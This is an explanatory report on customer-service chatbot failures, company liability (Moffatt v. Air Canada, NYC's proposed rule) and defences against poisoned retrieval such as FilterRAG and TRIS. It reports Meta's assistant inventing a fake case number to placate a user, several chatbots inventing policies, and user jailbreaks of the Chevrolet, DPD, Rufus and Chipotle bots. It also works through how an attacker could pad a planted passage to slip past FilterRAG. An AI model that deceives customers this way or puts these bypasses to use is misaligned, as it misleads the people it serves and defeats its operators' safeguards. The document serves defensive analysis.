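Articles about chatbot failures often treat very different events as the same. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes companies discovering that AI can be "weaponized" against them. Its examples are a car dealer's chatbot that a prankster manipulated and Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about refunds without being manipulated.

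An invented policy can mislead customers who ask in good faith and act on the answer, while a reply that a user provoked mostly embarrasses the company once someone posts it online. The transcript usually shows whether the user provoked the reply, but not where a false answer to an ordinary question came from. A screenshot is less reliable than a transcript because anyone can edit it. The best evidence is the company's logs or an admission from the company.

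### Answers that the chatbot invented

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that when they asked customer support why, a chatbot called "Sam" replied by e-mail that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, which didn't exist. According to eWeek, which quotes the e-mail from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, Sam described "one device per subscription" as a security feature.

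Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised on Reddit for the chatbot's incorrect response and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Anysphere also told users they could use Cursor on several machines and attributed the false rule to a hallucination, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, though it is unclear how many.

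*Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a New York Times article saying that several customers received the false rule. A planted passage could have had the same effect, but Anysphere's admission makes a hallucination by far the likelier cause. A model that receives the same question several times may well invent the same explanation each time if its documents don't contain the answer, and a company's help pages wouldn't cover an unannounced bug.

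Meta's support assistant apparently made up a support case. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos in Washington State, had trouble getting paid for his work on Facebook and needed to change his page's name to his legal name. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported in 2026 that he dealt with the assistant for days without getting the problem solved. When he pressed to speak to a person, the assistant said it was escalating his request and gave him a case number. He asked whether it had claimed to create a ticket just to satisfy him. It answered that it had "generated a fake Case ID to play along" and had not created a ticket.

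This admission is unreliable because Fisk Bennett's question suggested the answer, and a model that invents a case number can also agree with a false accusation. To open a real ticket, the assistant would have needed a tool connected to Meta's support system, so Meta's records should show whether it used one. Meta did not respond to three requests for comment over ten days. The problem lasted about a month and ended just as KIRO 7 was interviewing Fisk Bennett, which is some evidence that no ticket existed.

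Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the station that developers build chatbots to satisfy users, not necessarily to tell the truth. By that measure, a made-up ticket number is a success if it satisfies the customer. Her explanation is plausible, but it is about chatbots in general, and she did not have Meta's records either. Fisk Bennett has filed a complaint with the state's attorney general.

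### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City kept a chatbot for business owners online for more than two years despite repeated evidence that it gave false answers. The city launched it in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a website for city services, and built it on Microsoft's AI service. THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom, notes that the city had promised reliable information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages for businesses.

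The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (March 2024) reported that New York City's chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips and told landlords they could discriminate by source of income. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it also told users that a business could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

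Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal or professional advice. It also seems to have reduced the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Los Angeles had been more cautious. Its chief information officer said the city closely curated the content its chatbots used and that they did not rely on large language models, Fortune (2024) reported.

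The chatbot's answers remained inconsistent despite the warning. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the chatbot about business trash disposal, and it replied that it had no information. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Changing the word order, or writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", also changed the answers. Officials replied that generative AI may not always be consistent.

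The city's technology office claimed the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The Comptroller calculated rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, objecting that the office had used the wrong count of questions. The office had also left out responses it had marked as having room for improvement.

The two sides disagreed even more about customer feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 replies, 50 of them negatively. The Comptroller calculated negative feedback as 71% of rated replies. The office put it at about 2.25% of all responses, or roughly 50 out of 2,200.

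Neither percentage measures accuracy. Users rated only about 3% of the replies, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating. A false answer can also get a good rating. For example, an employer who reads that he may keep part of his workers' tips has no reason to complain if he believes the answer.

It is hard to say how many of the errors were hallucinations and how many came from poor retrieval without the passages the model received for each answer. Planted passages are unlikely to have caused the errors, because the chatbot was supposed to draw on the city's own pages. It is unclear whether any business broke the law by following the advice.

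In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

### An answer that the operator wrote

A reply that looks like a hallucination to a customer can also come from a script that the company's own staff wrote. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths found that Olive, its AI assistant, talked about its mother unprompted. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that, according to Woolworths, this probably came from an attempt to make Olive more personable. The company removed that part of the script.

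### Answers that users provoked

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealer in California. He noticed that the site's chatbot ran on ChatGPT and, out of curiosity, asked it to write a computer program. It did, and he posted screenshots. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how the screenshots spread and other people began competing to get sillier replies.

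Chris Bakke posted that he had bought a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 through a dealer's chatbot. He had first instructed the chatbot to agree with everything he wrote. Futurism reports that it then accepted his price for a car worth about $76,000 and called this a "legally binding offer". The dealer did not honour it, and Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that dealer's website. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that General Motors called the incident a reminder of the importance of human intelligence. Motor1's own attempt to get a car for a dollar failed.

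The public evidence is mostly screenshots. When The Autopian tested the chatbots about a day after the first reports, they refused questions unrelated to cars, so the site could not confirm the earlier replies. Better evidence comes from Fullpath, whose chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, recognised the chatbot as one of his company's and did not dispute that people had tricked it. He said the logs showed people trying for hours and mostly failing. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused, but it does not mention finding the $1 offer in them.

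Fullpath could also have calculated an attack success rate from the logs. Screenshots can't provide that rate because people post the attempts that work, so a reader can't tell whether a trick succeeded once in two tries or once in a thousand.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, couldn't get useful help from its chatbot or easily reach a person. BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that he then asked the chatbot to recommend better firms and to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. The chatbot called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world", wrote a poem criticising the company, and swore at him. One of his posts about the exchange got 800,000 views in 24 hours.

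DPD confirmed that the chatbot had malfunctioned, blamed a system update from the day before and disabled the AI part. The company had used AI in its chat for years, so the update may have weakened a restriction, but DPD's statement did not explain what had changed. At least one restriction seems to have remained, because Fortune (2024) reports that the chatbot said it was not allowed to swear and then swore when Beauchamp asked. If that rule was in its system prompt, a customer's request overrode a higher-ranking instruction. The update and the customer's requests therefore probably both contributed.

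Between late 2025 and early 2026, users also got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to give answers outside its intended purpose. Fast Company describes a case in which Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing but then listed places to get dangerous chemicals. In another case, Rufus suggested ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally.

Other users wanted free access to a language model. Reddit users worked out that Rufus ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and claimed they could get past a simple keyword filter to ask it general questions. Researchers at Lasso Security, an AI security company, warned that such use could be expensive for Amazon, but the actual cost is unclear. A post on X on 6 March 2026 again advertised free access to Claude through Amazon. Later that month, CX Foundation published an example from the industry analyst Ian Jacobs in which Rufus still went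 off topic.

Rufus probably had this weakness, since researchers, an analyst and ordinary users all reported it. The evidence for any single exchange is weaker than in the DPD case because these accounts include no confirmation from Amazon.

### The coding claims about McDonald's and Chipotle

In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn, Instagram and X claimed that McDonald's customer-service chatbot would debug computer code for free. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this, and that the screenshots and videos were probably fraudulent. Outsiders can't check the investigation, but the evidence for the claim is also poor. The Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so the number of posts doesn't make the claim more credible.

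The claim has nevertheless spread into professional writing. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), an article for the security company NeuralTrust, presents it as fact and uses it, along with similar claims about Chipotle and the supermarket chain Alcampo, as evidence of an industry-wide risk. The page, last updated in October 2026, still did so months after Fast Company's report.

The Chipotle case is less certain. In March 2026, a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda appeared to show Pepper, the restaurant chain's chatbot, answering coding questions. Hooda heads Docket, which CX Foundation lists as a supplier of chatbot-testing tools, so he had a commercial reason to publicise such a failure. Chipotle spokeswoman Sally Evans told the technology magazine CIO that someone had doctored the image, and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code.

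Other accounts contradict her. CX Foundation treats the incident as real and reports that Chipotle has since fixed it. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server, that another developer, Rob Dezendorf, used this to connect Pepper to a coding program, and that Chipotle then changed its product to stop this. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) dates the project to 5 June, more than a month after Fast Company repeated Chipotle's denial.

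The original image could be fake even if Pepper could write code. But Evans also denied that Pepper could do so, which is hard to reconcile with a working coding tool unless Chipotle changed the chatbot in the meantime. Gizmodo's account relies heavily on developers who enjoyed the publicity, and it doesn't describe an independent test. Users had given the project 824 stars on the software-sharing site GitHub, which is evidence that people liked it but not that it worked. The claim remains disputed, though Chipotle's server logs could probably settle it.

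### Why a poisoned help chatbot is hard to confirm

None of these incidents is a confirmed case in which an outsider planted a falsehood and a company's help chatbot repeated it to customers. The evidence is clearer for general assistants. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) gives more detail about Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist with the invented hot-dog title. He spent about 20 minutes on a fake article, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating it as fact, though Claude reportedly did not. The source of the falsehood is known because Germain wrote it himself.

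An operator who receives a complaint about a false answer has to work out what caused it. If someone typed the attack into the chat, a full transcript may be enough, as with Fullpath's logs. For a planted passage, the operator also needs to know which text the software retrieved, which many of the plugins in the UCSB study did not show. Even with better logs, the planted review may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

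Customers may not notice anything wrong either. The Chevrolet and DPD replies became famous because they were absurd. If a chatbot gives a returns period of 90 days instead of 30, a customer may discover the error only when the shop refuses her return. The shop could easily call the error a hallucination, correct the answer and investigate no further.

A simple calculation shows how little a lack of public cases would prove. Suppose that outsiders had poisoned n help chatbots, and that each case had an independent probability d of becoming public with its cause established. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

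(1 − d)ⁿ

With 100 cases and d = 1%, both invented figures, this is about 37%. Such attacks may also actually be rare, since a scammer can reach far more people through a general assistant than through one shop's chatbot, and can profit directly from a false phone number.

The table rates the evidence for the cause of each incident. That evidence can be weaker than the evidence that the chatbot gave the reply.

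| Incident | Cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's device limit, April 2025 | Hallucination | Strong: the company admitted the error and gave this cause |
| Meta's fake case number, reported 2026 | Probably a hallucination | Moderate: the customer's chat and a month's delay, but no reply from Meta |
| MyCity's false legal advice, 2023–2026 | Hallucination or poor retrieval | Strong that the answers were wrong; weak on the exact cause |
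| Woolworths' Olive and its "mother", February 2026 | Operator's own script | Fairly strong: the company gave this as the likely cause |
| Chevrolet dealer's $1 car, December 2023 | User's instructions | Strong: the supplier acknowledged the pranks and had logs |
| DPD's swearing and insults, January 2024 | User's requests, probably helped by a faulty update | Strong: screenshots, and the company confirmed a malfunction |
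| Rufus's off-topic and harmful answers, late 2025 to early 2026 | Users' instructions | Moderate: several separate reports, but no confirmation from Amazon |
| McDonald's coding claim, spring 2026 | Probably faked screenshots | Moderate: an anonymous source, and one image behind many posts |
| Chipotle coding claim, March to June 2026 | Disputed: faked image or users' instructions | Conflicting: the company's denial against reports of a working tool |

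## When a company is liable for what its chatbot said

A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's false answer may be able to recover it from the operator without finding out why the chatbot gave that answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered the airline to compensate Jake Moffatt even though it never explained why its chatbot had been wrong.

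### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But its reply linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not accept such requests after the trip.

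Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. Air Canada refused to refund the difference. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. This admission made the screenshot much stronger evidence than most chatbot screenshots that circulate online.

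The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false or misleading statement without reasonable care and causing a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt had to show that each of the claim's five elements was more likely true than not.

| Element | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was providing a service to a consumer |
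| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's advice contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| Air Canada made the statement negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

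Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) attributes the separate-entity claim to the airline, but the tribunal presented it as an implication of the airline's argument. The tribunal considered the chatbot part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

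The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. This reasoning would matter to any shop whose website gives the right returns period but whose chatbot gives a different one.

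Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, but did not submit the relevant part. The tribunal therefore found that the airline had not proved this defence. It did not decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected the airline.

The finding of negligence also gives little guidance on how carefully a company must test a chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. PYMNTS calls the policy "fabricated" and discusses the case under the heading of hallucinations, but the decision doesn't state whether the chatbot used a language model. Moffatt's conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have given a reply that staff had written in advance.

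### How the tribunal reached C$812.02

The tribunal awarded Moffatt the difference between what they had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. An employee had told Moffatt on the phone that these fares were about C$380 each way, and Air Canada offered no other figure. The tribunal calculated that, with taxes and charges, the two reduced fares would have cost C$979.48 and Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36. It added C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees to the difference of C$650.88, for a total of C$812.02. It did not deduct a C$200 coupon the airline had offered, because Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

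The calculation contains two small mistakes. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, and the parts of the first reduced fare add up to C$464.23 instead of the C$474.23 in the decision. By the tribunal's own figures, Moffatt should have received C$20 more.

The tribunal is the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court, according to Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case*. Moffatt can enforce the order against Air Canada through the Provincial Court of British Columbia, but the tribunal's reasoning does not bind other courts. An October 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, still describes the case as the most useful illustration of the problem and notes that the tribunal needed hardly any law specific to AI. A court elsewhere could reach the same result under its own rules on careless statements, or it could decide differently.

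### Why a lack of authority does not settle the matter

A company might argue that its chatbot had no authority to change the contract. According to the Mondaq analysis, this may determine whether the terms changed. But the customer may still have reasonably relied on a false statement, or missed a legal deadline because of it. The company may also have to investigate the error and find out whether it affected other customers.

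These questions belong to different areas of law.

| Area of law | Main question | What the company may owe | Support from Moffatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Did the company make a promise that binds it? | What it promised | None: the tribunal did not find that the chatbot had changed the contract |
| Misrepresentation | Did the customer lose money by reasonably relying on a careless false statement? | The loss that the statement caused | Direct |
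| Consumer protection | Did the company do something that a statute or regulation forbids? | Penalties, and sometimes compensation | None |
| Data protection | Did the company fail to protect personal information? | It depends on the law that applies | None |

The difference between contract and misrepresentation can decide who gets a refund. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, but its chatbot tells a customer that she has 90. She asks on day 10 and brings the item back on day 60. Even if the chatbot couldn't change the contract, she can argue that she would have returned the item in time if she had known the real limit. But if she first asks on day 40, she has already missed the deadline, so the false answer caused her no loss. She would then have to argue that the chatbot's answer binds the shop.

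Some lawyers think apparent authority could support such an argument. Under this rule, someone without real authority can bind a company if the company's own conduct makes that person appear to have it. In a mailing-list post about the Air Canada case, Hoyle (2024), of the London barristers' chambers One Essex Court, wrote that a company gives a chatbot apparent authority to answer customers' enquiries by putting it on its website. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on a Syracuse University website, goes further and argues that companies should be liable for their chatbots' promises. The tribunal in Moffatt did not decide the point.

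Authority to answer questions is also narrower than authority to set prices. An employee who can explain the returns policy usually has no authority to sell a car for a dollar. The case for a binding promise would be stronger if the company had built its chatbot to negotiate. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) notes that developers are working on such chatbots and the British company Luminance claims its model can negotiate contracts on its own.

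How a company presents its chatbot partly determines whether a customer can reasonably rely on its answers. Mondaq contrasts a public chatbot that gives office hours with one that greets a logged-in customer by name and tells her when her payment is due. A customer has much better reason to trust the second. In that case, a general warning that answers may contain errors may do little to protect the company, especially if the chatbot sounds certain and the customer can't easily reach a person. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* would give standard disclaimers no effect, while Mondaq treats them as one factor among several. The Moffatt decision mentions no disclaimer on the chatbot.

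### Rules for banks and other financial companies

A chatbot can also get a company into trouble without saying anything false. If a bank customer reports a transfer she did not make, the chatbot may reply politely but never pass her message to the disputes department.

Under US Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a customer can start the process for correcting an error by notifying the bank orally or in writing. She must identify herself and the account, explain why she thinks there is an error, and meet the deadline. The bank may ask for written confirmation within 10 business days, but the process begins with the oral notice. According to Mondaq, whether a chat message counts as notice depends on its content, the channel and the bank's procedures.

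Regulation Z, which covers credit, is stricter about form. A customer who disputes a billing error generally has to write to an address the lender has chosen, and the lender must receive the notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that contains the error. A chat message might not count as notice. If the chatbot tells the customer it has opened a dispute, she may let the deadline pass. The notice rule does not settle whether the lender is liable for misleading her.

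The CFPB warned in its 2023 report on chatbots that companies may be liable under existing financial law when their chatbots fail to comply with it. The agency said the report itself created no obligations and did not interpret any law. For example, according to a law firm's summary, *When Chatbots Go Rogue*, a chatbot's error may itself break the law if the law requires the information to be accurate.

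### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for automated customer service. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the city calls it the first of its kind in the country. The rule would cover telephone menus and rule-based chatbots as well as language models.

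New York City's proposed rules would require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system and let them reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business would have to explain how else to get help from a person. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* explains that the city would presume a business is acting deceptively if it gives customers no such way to reach a person, unless the business proves otherwise. Businesses also could not avoid responsibility for unlawful conduct by blaming the technology.

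The rule deals with false answers less directly. Under the wording quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), a business could not claim to offer customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to useless menus or answering with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". "Repeatedly and unreasonably" may apply to false answers as well as menus. If so, stating the wrong returns period once would probably not break the rule.

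Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and up to $3,500 for later ones, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). A separate bill, the POWER Act, would let consumers and some nonprofit organisations sue. According to National Law Review, statutory penalties could reach $2,500 per violation, and such suits could cover breaches of the chatbot rule if both measures pass in a suitable form.

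Businesses would also have to keep records of customer interactions for at least three years. The records would help a customer prove what the chatbot told her, though a transcript alone would not show whether a planted review caused the chatbot's answer.

It is unclear which companies the rule would cover. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that it would not cover airlines or national banks, which are under federal jurisdiction. National Law Review treats whether it would cover banks as an open question. If airlines are exempt, the rule would not help a New York passenger in Moffatt's position.

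Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that human staff will help much if they have to follow a script or lack the authority to fix anything.

The rule was still a proposal at the end of October. National Law Review gives 19 November as the date of the public hearing and the deadline for comments, while Legal 500, in an article dated 30 October, gives 18 December for both.

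### A planted answer

Suppose an outsider posts a review falsely saying that a shop accepts returns for 90 days, and the shop's chatbot repeats the claim to a customer who doesn't know about the review. She relies on the chatbot's answer and misses the real deadline.

Moffatt supports most of her claim. The shop owes her a duty of care, the answer is false, and she doesn't have to check it against the returns page. Negligence is uncertain because Air Canada offered no explanation for its chatbot's mistake, while this shop could argue that a stranger had manipulated its software.

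We can only infer how well that defence would work. A shop that let its software mix customers' reviews with its own policies would be in a weak position, particularly since Kaya and colleagues have publicly described the risk. A shop could more easily show that it had taken reasonable care if it had kept reviews out of its knowledge base and an intruder had then broken into its website.

The shop would also need evidence of the attack. When Air Canada failed to provide evidence about the bereavement fare, the tribunal assumed any such evidence would not have helped the airline. Another tribunal might assume the same about a shop that blamed an outsider but had no record of the retrieved text.

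### A promise that a customer coaxed out of the chatbot

A customer who instructs a chatbot to agree with everything, as with the Chevrolet dealer's $1 car, has a much weaker claim. She knows the company doesn't mean the offer, so she can't reasonably rely on it. This follows from the elements in Moffatt, though that case didn't involve a trick. A contract claim would probably fail too, since courts in many countries won't enforce an offer that the other side knows is a mistake. This is an inference from general contract law. The dealer's refusal to honour the price was a business decision and doesn't show what a court would have done.

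A polite request for 10% off is harder to judge. If the chatbot agrees, the customer may honestly believe she has a deal, because shops often give discounts of that size. She could argue that the chatbot had apparent authority and that she bought the item because of its answer.

A customer who forged the chatbot's offer in the conversation history would have no honest claim, but the shop might find it hard to prove the forgery from its logs.

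### Another company's records

In the earlier example of two shops on a shared platform, Alder's chatbot could reveal the special price that Birch gives a hotel chain. This would not be misrepresentation, because the information is true and Birch did not rely on it. Moffatt therefore doesn't support a claim by Birch, and any further conclusion about liability for such a leak is inference.

Birch's most obvious claim would be against the platform's supplier, if their contract requires the supplier to keep each tenant's records confidential. Birch probably has no contract with Alder, so it would need another legal basis for a claim against it. To get compensation, Birch would also normally have to prove a loss, for example by showing that other customers had demanded the hotel chain's price.

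Data-protection law generally protects information about people, so it usually wouldn't cover a company's price list, but it might cover the name and phone number of the hotel's buyer. This distinction would also matter in the Sage case, where the company never said whose business information its assistant had shown. Conversations with customers can contain personal information too. Moore & Van Allen's *Recent CFPB Releases Continue Focus on Bank Fees* notes that, in the CFPB's view, a financial company's duty to safeguard personal information extends to what customers type into a chat.

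## Protecting the knowledge base and the retrieval step

Keeping customers' reviews out of a shop's chatbot's knowledge base blocks one of the easiest ways for an outsider to plant a false returns period. It also helps the shop show that it took reasonable care. If a false passage gets in anyway, the software can remove it after the search or limit its influence on the answer. If a customer has received the false answer, the operator can try to trace it back to the passage.

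### Controlling what enters the knowledge base

The operator can give the software a list of approved sources, such as the returns page, the delivery page and the terms of sale, instead of letting it collect the whole website. A page that an intruder hides elsewhere on the site then stays out of the knowledge base. The list has to name individual pages, because approving the whole site would let the hidden page in.

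Each approved document also needs a named owner, an employee responsible for its content. The software can hold back every changed version until the owner approves it, which makes it harder for another employee to change "30 days" to "90 days" unnoticed. The owner can also remove last year's policy, because an outdated document can cause false answers even without an attack. A version history records who changed each document and when. The operator can use it to restore the correct text and to check what the chatbot could have read on the day it gave a disputed answer.

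These are ordinary rules for managing documents, and there is little research on how well they protect a chatbot. Xu and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on defences and found only four that mainly protect the knowledge base itself, although most attack papers start there. Two of the four cover recording where documents came from, and the other two cover tracing false answers afterwards. The case for approved sources and owners therefore rests mainly on how the attacks work, since an outsider has to add text to the knowledge base to poison it.

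### Finding reviews with UGCBuster

An approved page may still contain reviews. Kaya and colleagues developed a tool called UGCBuster to find such user-generated content. It relies on the structure of a web page's code, which is a tree of containers within containers. Sites usually put all their reviews in the same kind of container, so the tool can look for the container instead of judging every sentence. It works in four steps:

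1. It groups the text by its path through the tree. Review texts fall into one group and product descriptions into another.
2. A language model checks each group for signs of user-generated content, such as usernames, dates, comments, or questions with answers from other visitors.
3. The tool moves up the tree from the flagged groups to the highest container they share, so that it captures a review's rating and text together. It also merges overlapping results.
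4. It lists the containers with a confidence score, the evidence and sample text. The operator can exclude them, check them by hand or include them with stricter formatting.

The team tested UGCBuster on three pages from each of ten real online shops, some of which had irregular or outdated code. It consistently found the right containers and made one false identification. Scanning cost about $0.05 a page on average, so a full scan of a shop with 1,000 product pages would cost about $50.

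The sample is small, and pages from the same shop usually share a template, so the test is closer to ten independent trials than to 30. Even if UGCBuster missed nothing at any of the ten shops, it could miss reviews at up to about a quarter of shops in general. The researchers evaluated their own tool and do not report testing it on reviews written to deceive it. A reviewer normally can't move text into another container, but the language model uses the text as well as the structure, so a review that imitates a product description might mislead it.

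UGCBuster doesn't cover support tickets or uploaded documents. With reviews excluded, the chatbot also can't tell a customer whether other buyers found that a bottle leaks. A shop that wants such answers could keep reviews in a separate index and search it only when someone asks for opinions.

### Filtering passages by word density

A filter can check retrieved passages before the model receives them. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) introduced FilterRAG, which exploits a weakness in PoisonedRAG. An attacker who wants a short passage to match the question and state a false answer tends to fill it with words from both.

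The filter works as follows:

1. The software retrieves more passages than the chatbot needs.
2. A small language model answers the question from each passage separately.
3. The filter counts how often words from the question and this answer, or words with similar meanings, appear in the passage. It divides the count by the number of different words in the passage.
4. It removes passages that score 0.2 or more, and the chatbot's model receives the best k of the rest.

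The score in the third step is

density = (occurrences of matching words) / (number of different words in the passage)

Suppose a planted passage about returns has 25 different words and 15 occurrences of matching words. Its density is 0.6, so the filter removes it. A long returns page with 200 different words and 30 matches would have a density of 0.15 and stay. But the filter would also remove a short official answer with 15 different words and nine matches, because its density is 0.6 too. This could be a problem for customer service, where companies often publish short answers to common questions.

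In the tests, FilterRAG removed most of the planted text. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, attack success fell from 88% to 3%. Accuracy was 83% before the attack, 11% during the attack without the filter and 76% with it. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, trains a small classifier on several features, including density and perplexity. It reduced attack success to 2% and kept accuracy at 81%.

However, the researchers had the software retrieve exactly two planted and two genuine passages, then pass two of them to the model, so a perfect filter would always leave enough genuine text. In a real attack, all the retrieved passages might be planted, and removing them would leave the model with nothing to answer from.

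With GPT-4 on MS-MARCO, tightening the filter's cut-off to 0.1 reduced attack success from 9% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 62% because the filter removed more genuine passages. Loosening the cut-off to 0.3 raised attack success to 20%.

Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG passages and do not report attacks by someone who knew about the filter. Such an attacker could try to lower the density by adding unrelated words. In the returns example, adding 60 words that match neither the question nor the answer would reduce the planted passage's score from 0.6 to about 0.18, just below the cut-off. The attack could still fail, because the longer passage might rank lower in the search.

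### TRIS and its three checks

A filter that relies on one sign is easy to avoid once an attacker knows the sign. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, therefore combine three checks:

- **Clustering:** A second embedding model converts the retrieved passages into new vectors. The software sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group.
- **Opening words:** The software compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and removes passages whose wording overlaps too closely. This targets the copy of the question that PoisonedRAG puts at the front.
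- **Consistency:** A language model first answers the question from memory. It then removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they show evidence of a legitimate update. If it isn't confident, it keeps the passage.

TRIS uses the first two checks by default and adds the third only when their results differ. The researchers planted five passages for each of the 100 questions in each set, retrieved 50 passages and used GPT-3.5 to answer.

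| Question set | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, TRIS | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76% | 33% | 74% | 67% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 13% | 58% | 87% | 14% |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 32% | 76% | 64% | 4% |

Most of this protection came from the check on the opening words. That check alone reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, while clustering alone reduced it to 33%. The check works well because the standard attack copies the question, but an official list of common questions has the same structure. If a customer types nearly the same question as a heading in that list, TRIS could remove the shop's own answer. None of the reported tests covers this case.

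Munir and colleagues tested attackers who knew the general design of TRIS and reworded the question at the front of each planted passage. The rewording hardly affected the search: on average, 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50 on Natural Questions. With the first two checks, the attack succeeded on 32% of questions. Adding the third check cut this to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it also added about 16–19 seconds per question, and few customers would wait that long in a chat.

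The researchers did not test TRIS against attackers who knew its second embedding model or exact cut-offs. Such attackers could try to write passages that land in the largest group.

The consistency check would also do little to protect a small shop's returns policy, because the model doesn't know the policy from training. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the check made no decision on any. It removed none of the 50 genuine passages, and the other two checks removed all 30 planted ones. The exception for legitimate updates could also let CorruptRAG passages through, since they describe the true answer as outdated. Munir and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG and variations of it.

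The number of retrieved passages matters even more. When the software retrieved only five, attacks succeeded on 85–93% of questions despite TRIS, and accuracy was 9–17%. Munir and colleagues explain that clustering is unreliable with so few passages. If planted passages make up the largest group, clustering keeps them and discards the genuine ones. TRIS also returns the original passages if its checks remove everything, which may add to the problem when all five are planted. An operator using TRIS therefore has to retrieve at least ten passages before filtering, even if the chatbot's model needs only a few.

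### Answering from each passage separately

Instead of identifying the planted passage, the software can limit how much any one passage affects the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call their method RobustRAG. It isolates the passages and then combines the answers:

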